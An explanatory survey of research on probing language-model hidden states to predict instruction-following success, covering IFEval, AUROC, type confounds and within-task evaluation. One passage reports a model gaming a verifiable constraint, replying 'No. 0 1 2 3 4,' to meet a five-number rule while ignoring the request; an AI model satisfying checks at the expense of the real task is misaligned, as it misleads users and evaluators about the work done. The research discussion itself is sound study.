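# Internal representations that predict whether a language model will follow an instruction

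## Hidden states, probes and instruction-following success

Language models often break requirements that are short, clear and easy to check. Some researchers train small classifiers on the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether the answer will do what the user asked. *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a résumé containing three particular keywords and gets one that contains only one of them. The four open models in the study, which have up to 13 billion parameters, include required keywords most of the time. Could somebody with access to the model's internal state have predicted this failure before the model wrote the first word?

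### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models Heo and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and the 13-billion-parameter version has 40. In models of this size, each vector contains a few thousand numbers.

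Each layer does two things to the row. Attention brings information to each position from other positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step like this:

h′ = h_previous + Attention(h_previous)

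h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so information from an early layer can persist to the last one. The vector for one position after one layer is called a *hidden state*. A result about "the hidden state" means little unless it specifies both the layer and the position.

Some forecasts use attention directly. For every position, the model computes a set of positive weights over that position and the ones before it, which add up to one. To measure how well the positions match, it takes the dot product of a "query" vector at the receiving position and a "key" vector at each position that supplies information. It scales these products and normalises them with a softmax function to get the weights, then adds the supplied information in proportion to them. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sports and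 animals and drop the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own weights.

In the résumé prompt, *constraint attention* is the share of attention weight on the tokens stating the keyword requirement. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance, so a low share does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the instruction, though it may sometimes mean that.

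Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last position of the prompt is the first that can combine everything the user wrote. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this position. The *prompt-final state* is the hidden state there before the model produces any output. Heo and colleagues call it the "first token", which is easy to misread as the first token of the answer.

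### What counts as following an instruction

Instruction-following success, or *compliance*, means that the answer meets the stated requirement, even if it is wrong or useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompt made an ordinary request but also required exactly five numbers in the response, and the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which complies. Language-model judges rated how well this reply answered the request at 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the requirement. Across the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared, higher compliance tended to come with lower answer quality. The résumé fails in the opposite way, since it might be excellent but lacks two keywords. A classifier that predicts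 compliance well may therefore not predict answer quality.

A second distinction is between the *instruction type* and the *task*. Writing a résumé and writing a joke about programmers are tasks. "Include these keywords" is an instruction type that can go with either. In Heo and colleagues' dataset, the résumé must contain "skills", "technology" and "career", and the joke must contain "humor", "code" and "life". The résumé task also appears with other instruction types, such as requiring a fixed closing sentence or forbidding certain words.

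To train a classifier, researchers need a label for each answer showing whether it followed the instruction. These labels usually come from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, all of which a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, a reply entirely in lower case, or a postscript. Zhou, Lu and colleagues attached one to three of these instructions to a base request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand.

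Even program checks produce errors. One example from Zhou and colleagues requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break an exact text match, and a strict check records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, which tries eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version complies. But the loose check can wrongly pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit. Heo and colleagues report success rates by the loose check, so a few of their successes may be false passes.

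The alternative is to use a language model as the *grader*, meaning whatever decides from the output whether the model complied. Requirements such as "keep a friendly tone" are hard to grade any other way. But when Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored identical responses with three different judges in *ComplexIF*, a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge, although the ranking of models hardly changed. A classifier learns whatever errors its labels contain, which is why Heo and colleagues chose IFEval's instructions, which a program can check. However, programs can check fewer kinds of instructions. A program that inspects the output text cannot tell whether a model obeyed "read each file individually", because the text may look the same either way (*The Compliance Gap*, 2026).

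IFEval is also an old test. In 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement on 77% of its prompts under the strict check, and PaLM 2 Small did so on 43%. Frontier models now score close to the maximum, according to Xu and colleagues. On their own benchmark, which spreads several requirements over a conversation, the best of 14 models succeeded on only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. Near-maximum scores are a problem for forecasting research because a classifier needs failures to learn from. Small open models still fail many of IFEval's instructions, and anyone who downloads their weights can examine their hidden states.

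### Training a probe and scoring it

The classifier is usually a linear *probe*. It takes a hidden state h and returns a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the forecast probability of compliance:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a *direction* in the space of hidden states, and the forecast rises as the state lies further along it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, note that researchers use such directions both to measure a property and to intervene on it.

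An experiment runs as follows.

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and keep the answers. Heo and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable next token, so that each prompt has one answer and one verdict.
2. Grade each answer, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The résumé with one keyword out of three gets a 0, the same as a résumé with none.
3. Store the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for every prompt.
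4. Train the probe on some of the prompts, adjusting w and b until p is high for successes and low for failures.
5. Apply the probe to the remaining prompts and compare its forecasts with the verdicts.

Only testing on prompts left out of training can show whether a probe has found anything. Heo and colleagues paired five instruction types with 100 tasks and trained on 70 of the tasks, which makes about 350 training prompts, while each hidden state holds more than 3,000 numbers. With so many weights and so few examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training successes from the training failures perfectly, even if the labels are random. Barez and colleagues also recommend training a second probe on random labels as a control and reporting how far the real probe outperforms it. They prefer simple probes because a large nonlinear one may compute the property from unrelated features,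 in which case its success reveals little about how the model represents that property.

Holding out tasks from a probe's training data tests whether it can predict compliance with familiar types of instruction on new tasks. Holding out a whole type of instruction is a harder test, because the probe must predict compliance with a type it was never trained on. Heo and colleagues' probes worked on new tasks but did little better than guessing on new types of instruction.

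Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe gives three successes scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failures scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, only one is in the wrong order, the success at 0.4 and the failure at 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

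Accuracy would be misleading here because a forecaster can score well without distinguishing successes from failures. In the study by Heo and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat followed the instruction "do not use these words" only 19% of the time, so a forecaster that always predicts failure would be right 81% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5 (tied scores count as half a correct pair). AUROC can be calculated only when there are both successes and failures. Phi-3-mini, another of the four models, met every requirement to use a word a given number of times, so it had no AUROC for that task. AUROC also depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave it at 0.83, although every success would then have a forecast probability below 10%. Anyone who wants to hold back doubtful answers still has to pick a threshold and count the errors on each side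 of it.

### Encoding, predicting and causing

Three claims are easily confused in descriptions of these experiments: that a hidden state encodes the instruction, that it predicts compliance, and that it causes compliance. If a probe can recover from the prompt-final state that the résumé must contain "skills", "technology" and "career", the state encodes the instruction. This is a modest finding, because the words are in the prompt, and it could hold just as well for résumés that turn out to lack two of them. Showing that the state predicts compliance requires labels from the grader and a ranking that puts compliant answers above non-compliant ones. To show causation, a researcher has to change the state and see whether compliance changes.

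A probe can seem to predict whether a model will follow an instruction when it only recognises the type of instruction, if some types are harder than others. In the data of Heo and colleagues, Phi-3-mini included required keywords 94% of the time but ended with the required sentence only 14% of the time. These rates imply that, on an equal mix of the two, a probe that recognises the instruction type but has no information about the individual answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.90. It could not pick out the one bad résumé among many with the same keyword requirement, so scores within a single instruction type are more informative than a pooled score. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a controlled version of the problem, in which the representation did not contain the target concept at all. The probe's accuracy was near 50% when the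 concept was unrelated to the model's main task, and rose as the two became correlated in the data.

Prediction does not establish a cause. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), points out that a probe finds a correlation between a representation and a property but leaves open whether the model uses that property to make its predictions. Later layers may ignore it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model answered wrongly but a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that flipped the model's prediction when swapped between inputs, although probes could read little about the count from them.

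How much this matters depends on the purpose. For a warning that an answer is likely to fail, prediction is enough, and nobody needs to know why the probe works. Repairing the answer requires a cause. One test is *steering*, which usually means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during generation; Heo and colleagues did this with the résumé and got all three keywords. Another is to remove whatever lies along the probe's direction:

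h_new = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step w·h_new is zero, so the probe gives every state the same score. If compliance then falls, the removed component probably contributed to it, though the edit may also have damaged something else. If compliance stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may carry the same information along other directions.

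## The first probe for instruction-following success

Several later studies of compliance build on one by Heo and colleagues at Apple, the University of Cambridge and the University of Pennsylvania. They first posted it in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Researchers had already used linear probes to look for signs of truthfulness and hallucination, and Heo and colleagues applied the same method to compliance. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 from 2023 and Phi-3 from 2024, are now old. Their central finding is that a probe can rank prompts, before the model writes anything, by how likely the model is to comply. Results from newer models of similar size give this some support, but the evidence for a general signal of compliance is much weaker.

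### Five instruction types on the same 100 tasks

IFEval has about 20 tasks for each of its 25 instruction types, and each type has its own tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe is detecting instruction-following success or the kind of task. Suppose most of the prompts requiring a postscript ask for a letter, and the model usually includes one. A probe that scores well on these prompts might only be detecting letters, and 20 prompts per type are too few to rule this out.

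Heo and colleagues therefore built a modified dataset, IFEval-simple. They kept five instruction types that they thought likely to come up in practical AI agents:

- include certain keywords
- avoid certain keywords
- use keywords a set number of times
- leave a set number of placeholders for the reader to fill in
- end with a given sentence

They dropped instruction types they considered too complex or impractical, such as a ban on punctuation. They then used GPT-4 to generate 100 tasks similar to those in IFEval and paired every task with each remaining type, which gave 500 prompts.

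The task gives no information about the instruction type, because the résumé appears once with each of the five types. But tasks can still differ in difficulty. For example, a model might break instructions of every type more often in long answers than in short ones. A probe that detected the expected length would then do well on new tasks too.

### Models, positions and layers

The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct. On IFEval-simple they complied 57%, 61%, 58% and 71% of the time, so each produced plenty of successes and failures.

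Write the prompt as tokens x₁ … xₙ and the answer as y₁ … yₘ. Heo and colleagues recorded hidden states at three positions:

- after xₙ, the end of the prompt (the prompt-final state)
- after the first m/2 tokens of the answer
- after yₘ, the end of the answer

At each position, the researchers took the hidden state from an "early", a "middle" and a "last" layer. These were layers 16, 32 and 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model and layers 14, 26 and 32 in the others, so even the "early" layer was at least two-fifths of the way up. They describe the direction they found as lying in the "input embedding space", which usually refers to the vectors that enter the first layer, but they mean the hidden states from these later layers.

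Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, keeps chance out of the labels, but it makes the scores less applicable to the many chat products that pick tokens partly at random. In those products, the same prompt can get a compliant answer one time and a non-compliant one the next. The prompt-final state is the same both times because the random choices come after it, so no probe at that position could distinguish the two answers. At best, it could estimate how often the model complies.

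The researchers trained a linear probe for 1,000 passes over the data, using weight decay to keep the weights small and so reduce overfitting somewhat. They then ran two tests.

The first test used tasks the probe had not been trained on. For each of five random seeds, they held out 30 of the 100 tasks, which gave 150 test prompts per seed. All five instruction types appeared in both the training and test sets.

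The second test used a new instruction type. The probe was trained on four types and scored on the fifth, with each type left out in turn. It had 400 training prompts, more than in the first test, and had seen every task, so neither a smaller training set nor unfamiliar tasks would explain a lower score.

### The scores

The table gives AUROC at the early layer.

| Model | New tasks, end of prompt | New tasks, middle of answer | New tasks, end of answer | New instruction type, end of prompt |
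|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The prompt-final state clearly helps predict success on new tasks. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the probe ranks a success above a failure about three times in four, before the model starts its response. The standard deviation over the five runs was between 0.02 and 0.04, so the result depends little on which tasks the researchers held out, although all the tasks came from the same set of 100.

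Heo and colleagues also plotted the states at the end of the prompt using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the states vary most and does not use the success labels. For the three keyword types, successes and failures from the unseen tasks fell in visibly different regions. The researchers interpreted this as support for a consistent direction, but the plot alone does not establish one because the regions may correspond to instruction types.

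When the instruction type was new, the average scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing. With keyword inclusion held out, however, the probes for Llama-2-13B-chat and Phi-3-mini reached 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the layer. With forbidden keywords held out, Mistral's probe scored only 0.41 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. One speculative explanation is that a state that favours insertion might help with the other four types, which all ask the model to put something into the text, and hurt when the instruction is to leave words out.

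But each of these scores comes from at most 100 prompts, so guessing alone will often score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The Phi-3-mini score for keyword inclusion is even less reliable, because that model included the keywords 94% of the time, which leaves only about six failures for calculating the AUROC.

Four training types may be too few for a probe to learn what they have in common. Heo and colleagues checked this with a larger set that paired each instruction type with 20 tasks. The main text gives the number of types as 25, but the appendix gives it as 23, in eight categories. The results were similar. They concluded that there is probably no "global" direction for compliance with all instructions, and suggested that models may represent success differently for different types. This is a reasonable reading, but it applies only to linear probes at the layers tested. A more complicated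 function of the model's internal state could still generalise.

The drop may also look larger than it is, because recognising the instruction type can raise the score in the first test but not in the second, where every test prompt has the same type.

In the middle of the answer, the probe does little better than guessing at any of the three layers (0.49 to 0.58), even though the model has already written half the text and can still draw on the states from the prompt through attention. Heo and colleagues think the state at that point mostly holds information about the next token. The states may also be harder to compare, because the middle of an answer can be a comma in one case and half a noun in another, while the end of the prompt is always the same kind of position. In either case, the low scores show only that this probe could not read the information from that position, and the model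 may still have it.

At the end of the answer, the probe's scores recover, but only to about their level at the end of the prompt. Heo and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome is largely settled early. However, the finished text fully determines whether the keywords are present, and a short program can check this with hardly any errors, while the probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.73 from the final state. The similar scores could mean that the probe predicts the outcome well from the prompt, or that it detects the outcome poorly even after the answer is complete.

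The choice of layer usually made little difference. At the end of the prompt, the early layer scored higher than the middle one in all four models, but only by 0.02 or 0.03, about as much as scores varied between runs. The last layer scored the same as the middle one or lower, and in Phi-3-mini the score fell from 0.88 to 0.65. On new instruction types, scores showed no pattern across layers. The headline scores use whichever of the three layers did best on the test tasks, so they are slightly too high.

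### What "knowing internally" claims

The question in the paper's title is whether language models "know" internally when they follow instructions. The abstract defines knowing narrowly, as having representations that contain information that "correlates with instruction-following success". By this definition, these four models do know, at least for instruction types the probe has seen.

This definition of "knowing" sets a low standard. If a model tended to fail on long tasks, and its hidden state reflected the length of the task, then the model would "know" in this sense that it was about to fail. The definition doesn't require the model to use the information or be able to report it. Greedy decoding makes the standard even easier to meet. The prompt and the model's weights then completely determine the answer, so the information needed to predict compliance must be present in some form.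 The probe adds evidence that part of this information is easy to extract, by a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector.

In an earlier version of the paper, the abstract did not define the phrase, and the introduction said that success on new tasks showed that the direction captures "a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". That version already included the table of near-chance scores on new instruction types. The final introduction drops the claim and says that the direction does not generalise to unseen types, which fits those scores better.

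Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) write in their conference poster, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, that models "may possess an inherent ability to predict" whether they will follow an instruction. But in these experiments the prediction comes from a probe that the researchers trained on several hundred graded answers. Showing that the model itself makes a prediction would require evidence that it uses the signal or can express it. The researchers ran two further experiments on what the direction means, rephrasing the prompts in one and steering the models along the direction in the other. Steering raised compliance modestly, which is relevant to whether the direction has an effect but does not show that the model forecasts its own success.

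Heo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a limited set of models and tasks, and they call for tests on other models and more varied instructions. They used simple methods and suggest that other ways of training the probes might handle a change of domain better. They also acknowledge that their scores apply to single requirements that a program can check, and that complex prompts with several purposes are more realistic.

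### Newer and larger models

There seems to be no published rerun of IFEval-simple on newer or larger models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt by rewording it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a detail such as the word limit. They then trained a linear probe on the prompt-final state of each of two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 prompts that the model had followed and 200 that it had not. On a further 1,200 prompts, split evenly between successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.757 for Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Qwen2.5-7B.

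These scores are close to those for the 7-billion-parameter models in the older study. They may be somewhat too high, because Dong and colleagues report the layer that did best on the test prompts, and because variants of the same original prompt could have ended up in both the training and test sets, even though the sets did not overlap. The best layer was the 17th in Qwen3-8B and the 27th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the slight advantage of early layers did not carry over to the second model. Dong and colleagues describe the probes as "far from being a reliable predictor".

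Dong and colleagues also tried two simpler predictors, and both did worse than the probe. Asking the model to rate its confidence that it would follow the prompt, from 0 to 9, gave an AUROC of 0.549 for Qwen3-8B and 0.518 for Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt's wording is under the model, gave 0.497 and 0.529. So the models' hidden states contained information about compliance that their stated confidence barely reflected. This makes it awkward to say that the models "know" in the everyday sense whether they will comply, since people who know something can usually say it.

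Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for nine kinds of requirement. Like Heo and colleagues, they found weak transfer from one kind to another. But their probes stayed near chance until the answer began, which conflicts with the older study's main result on the prompt-final state. The conflict still needs explaining, but it is not a failed replication, because the two studies' data and labels differ in several ways.

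A probe trained on a stronger model would have few failures to learn from. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 complied with 95.9% of IFEval prompts under the strict check, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with 92.1%. If the Llama model did as well on IFEval-simple, a test set of 150 prompts would contain about 12 failures, too few for a precise AUROC. It satisfied all ten versions of a prompt only 71% of the time, so a larger set of such variants would supply more failures. Nobody appears to have used them to train a compliance probe on this model.

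The closest evidence for a model above 13 billion parameters concerns success in general, such as getting the right answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on states recorded between the instruction and the answer, including in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. At the model's highest reasoning setting, a linear probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, and a small nonlinear network reached 0.76. Under standard decoding, without variable amounts of reasoning, nonlinear probes offered little or no improvement over linear ones. If compliance behaves the same way, a linear probe like Heo and colleagues' would lose some accuracy on models that reason first, even where the hidden state still contains the signal.

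## What the predictive direction represents

Training a probe produces a direction, but it does not explain what varies along that direction. Heo and colleagues call theirs the "instruction-following dimension", which assumes an answer. There are at least four candidates, and each makes a different prediction:

- If the direction represents compliance in general, the probe should also work on instruction types it was not trained on.
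- If it represents the instruction type, the probe should do well on new tasks but fail to rank answers to prompts of the same type.
- If it represents difficulty, the forecast should rise when somebody makes the requirement easier.
- If it represents wording, the forecast should change when somebody rephrases the prompt but keeps its meaning.

A probe could also combine several of these. Based on the published evidence, recognizing the instruction type could explain most, and perhaps all, of the original result.

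### Recognising the instruction type

Suppose there are five instruction types with 100 prompts each, and a model complies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of them. A predictor scores each prompt using only the success rate of its type. The 300 successes and 200 failures form 60,000 pairs of one success and one failure. The predictor ranks 46,000 pairs correctly because the success comes from the easier type, ties on 8,000 because both prompts have the same type, and ranks the other 6,000 incorrectly. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (46,000 + 4,000) / 60,000, or about 0.83, although the predictor has no information about any individual answer.

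A better predictor might also rank the answers perfectly within each type, while still scoring every prompt of an easier type above every prompt of a harder one. Its AUROC would be only 0.90, so the pooled score barely reflects how well a predictor ranks answers within a type.

The appendix of Heo and colleagues' paper gives success rates for each instruction type, which allows the same calculation for their four models. The table's middle columns show the percentage of compliant answers, and the last two show AUROC. The type-only figures are calculated from the success rates, and the probe figures are the published scores on new tasks for probes applied at the end of the prompt.

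| Model | Include keywords | Avoid keywords | Keyword frequency | Placeholders | End sentence | Type only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 79 | 19 | 86 | 76 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 87 | 28 | 92 | 80 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 86 | 36 | 91 | 51 | 27 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-mini | 94 | 32 | 100 | 87 | 14 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

In all four models, the instruction type alone gives a higher AUROC than the probe. The models rank in the same order in both columns, from Mistral (lowest) to Phi-3-mini (highest). The gaps between the columns are small, and with only 150 test prompts per run, chance could explain any one of them. But a probe that detected both the instruction type and a useful signal of compliance should beat the type-only figure, and none did. The probes scored about as well as a probe would if it detected only the type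 and fit some noise in its 350 training prompts.

This comparison assumes that Heo and colleagues pooled the five instruction types when they calculated AUROC. They don't say so, but their description implies it, since they split the data only by task and report one score for each model and position. The Phi-3-mini results also suggest pooling. That model followed every keyword frequency instruction, so AUROC can't be calculated for that type. Heo and colleagues explain this gap in their table of scores by type, but they mention no gap in the scores for new tasks. If they instead averaged separate scores for each type, the type confound would disappear, and the probes' scores of 0.74 to 0.88 would be good evidence of a signal within types. The Phi-3-mini figure has another problem, because the model's five success rates average 65%, while the paper elsewhere gives 71%.

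The same confound affects the plots in which successes and failures for the three keyword types fell in different regions. For Llama-2-7B-chat, about 70% of the failures on these types come from prompts that forbid words, and about 90% of the successes from the other two types. A plot that separated only the types would therefore look much like one that separated success from failure. The separation became less clear when Heo and colleagues added the remaining two types.

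Dong and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures for their two Qwen probes. This does not solve the problem, because hard types would still supply most of the failures unless the numbers were also equal within each type.

### Comparing answers within a type

Researchers who try to predict whether AI agents will fail face a similar problem. These agents are language models that work through a job in many steps, for example by editing code and running tests. Published predictors of whether a run will fail often reach an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of this performance comes from recognising hard jobs.

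In one example, the same agent attempted two programming problems ten times each. It solved one problem nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its problem's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either problem, its AUROC is 0.50 because all ten runs get the same score.

Their remedy is *within-task AUROC*, which compares successes and failures only when the same model attempted the same job. For each combination of model and job, u, let S_u be the number of successes, F_u the number of failures and A_u the AUROC among those runs alone. Then:

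A_within = Σ(S_u × F_u × A_u) / Σ(S_u × F_u)

Combinations with more success–failure pairs count for more, and those where every attempt had the same outcome drop out. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of this score and the AUROC over all other pairs:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

The weight w is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same model and task. In the agent data, w was below 0.1%, so the pooled score contained almost no information about individual runs. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor based only on past failure rates had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543.

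Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted 500 coding problems ten times. The probes used states from after one, three, five or ten turns, and their average within-task AUROC was close to the chance level of 0.5, at 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The method could detect a signal, since a planted feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, and probes on the real hidden states identified the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. For Laguna, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. Prediction was better later in a run with the Llama 3 agents, where a predictor that used observable behaviour reached 0.598 after ten turns.

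For compliance, the equivalent is to compare pairs of answers from one model to prompts of one instruction type. In Heo and colleagues' data, such pairs make up only 9% to 14% of the total, depending on the model. The pooled score of 0.77 for Llama-2-7B-chat could therefore reflect scores of 0.5 within types and 0.81 across them, or 0.9 within types and 0.75 across them. Within-type scores for new tasks would settle this, and the researchers could calculate them from the forecasts they already have, but they do not report them. Their scores on held-out types do compare prompts of a single type, but those probes were not trained on that type.

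The weak agent results are a poor basis for predicting a within-type score, because repeated attempts at one coding problem start from identical prompts, while two prompts that forbid keywords differ in their tasks and forbidden words. A probe could use those differences to score well above 0.5, but it might be detecting how hard each prompt is rather than a separate signal of compliance.

A stricter test would compare only answers sampled from the same prompt. A probe on the prompt-final state gives all of these answers the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Before the agent's first action, one of the agent predictors had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 but a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. Such a predictor cannot pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, but it can still help decide which prompts need a better model or a second attempt.

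### Difficulty and wording

Heo and colleagues tried to interpret their direction by changing prompts and measuring how the hidden state moved. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and made three kinds of change, with five modified versions of each prompt for each kind:

- For familiarity, they kept the instruction and replaced the task with one whose text the model found more predictable.
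- For difficulty, they relaxed the requirement, for example by cutting a list of four keywords to one.
- For phrasing, they had GPT-4 reword the task and the instruction, then used GPT-4 again to check that the meaning was the same.

They averaged the hidden states of the five versions and subtracted the state for the original prompt. This gives a difference vector d, which they compared with the probe's direction w using cosine similarity:

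cos(d, w) = d·w / (‖d‖ ‖w‖)

A value of 1 means the change moved the state exactly along the direction, and 0 means it moved the state at right angles to the direction. In both models tested, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, rephrasing lined up with the direction more than the other two changes did. Heo and colleagues conclude that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty. They suggest that this explains why models fail to follow simple instructions and why rewording a prompt can help.

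This is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 prompts of one instruction type and two models from the same family. The analysis also compares only vectors and does not check whether rewording the prompts changed how often the models complied. A rephrasing could move the model's internal state along the direction without affecting the answer, especially if the direction mostly represents the instruction type.

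The type of instruction could explain the result. The original prompts state each type in similar words, such as "Do not include the following keywords". Rephrasing removes this standard wording, while shortening the keyword list or changing the task keeps it. If the probe recognises the type partly from the standard wording, rephrasing should move the state along the probe's direction more than the other changes do. Averaging five rephrased versions makes this more likely, because it cancels what is particular to each version and keeps what they share, including the absence of the standard wording.

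Some of the rewordings may also change the instruction's meaning. In the example Heo and colleagues give, the original instruction calls for a résumé with keywords such as coding, Python, computer and experience. The reworded version calls for writing about a résumé and joins the last two keywords with "or", so a response that includes only one of those two could reasonably count as following it.

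Other evidence does show that wording affects compliance. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's success rate fell from 95.9% on the original IFEval prompts to 90.4% when it also had to comply with all three reworded variants. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the rate fell from 58.0% to 41.4%. If the model samples its tokens at random, some of this drop might appear even if it had to succeed four times on an identical prompt.

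But changing the content of the prompt lowered the rates more than rewording it did. When the three variants each added a harmless extra requirement, the rates were 86.5% for GPT-5 and 33.3% for Qwen3-0.6B. When the variants changed a detail of the requirement or the task, the rates were 88.7% and 34.2%. Dong and colleagues also found that raising a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that phrasing matters but the requirement itself does not. But they concern the models' behaviour, so they do not show what Heo and colleagues' direction represents.

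Heo and colleagues' results count against general task difficulty as an explanation. If some tasks made all instructions harder to follow, and the probe had learned to recognise those tasks, it should have ranked prompts with a held-out instruction type better than chance, because the tasks were the same. On average, it barely did. The probe could still be detecting difficulty that is specific to the type of instruction, since a long answer gives the model more chances to include a required word but also more chances to use a forbidden one.

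### The search for a general signal

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested directly whether Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B each have a single representation of compliance for different kinds of instruction. They used nine kinds of requirement. Four concern form or length more than meaning: an exact number of characters, an exact number of words, valid JSON (a structured data format), and the absence of a given word. The other five are the presence of a given word, a given topic, a given sentiment, a given level of formality, and toxic or non-toxic content.

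Their data avoid the type confound because half the answers for each requirement are successes and half are failures, so knowing the type does not help predict success. They achieved this balance by reusing good answers with the wrong prompts. For example, a correct 20-word sentence serves as a failure for a prompt that asks for five words. However, most of the answers did not come from the model under study. The researchers collected texts from four language models and several existing datasets, then passed each one through the model together with a prompt. Their probes therefore test whether the hidden states reflect a match between a prompt and a given text, not whether they predict what the model will write.

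The study compared "specialist" probes, each trained on one requirement, with a general probe trained on all nine. The general probe's average accuracy was 0.68 on Gemma, 0.72 on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, which is 0.04 to 0.08 below the average specialist. However, it beat the topic specialist in all three models, the sentiment specialist in Llama and the toxicity specialist in Qwen, so the results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that it consistently did worse. These accuracies are averaged over every layer and position, including positions before the answer where the probes were near chance, so they understate what the best probes could do.

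A small gap of this kind would not establish a shared representation either, because one weight vector can approximate the sum of nine unrelated directions and work moderately well for all of them. A nonlinear probe could learn nine separate checks. Testing a probe on a requirement it wasn't trained on is a better test, and the results varied. In Llama, the topic probe was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on leaving out a word, but other single-requirement probes worked only on their own requirement. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that related requirements share some skills but that no single mechanism underlies them all.

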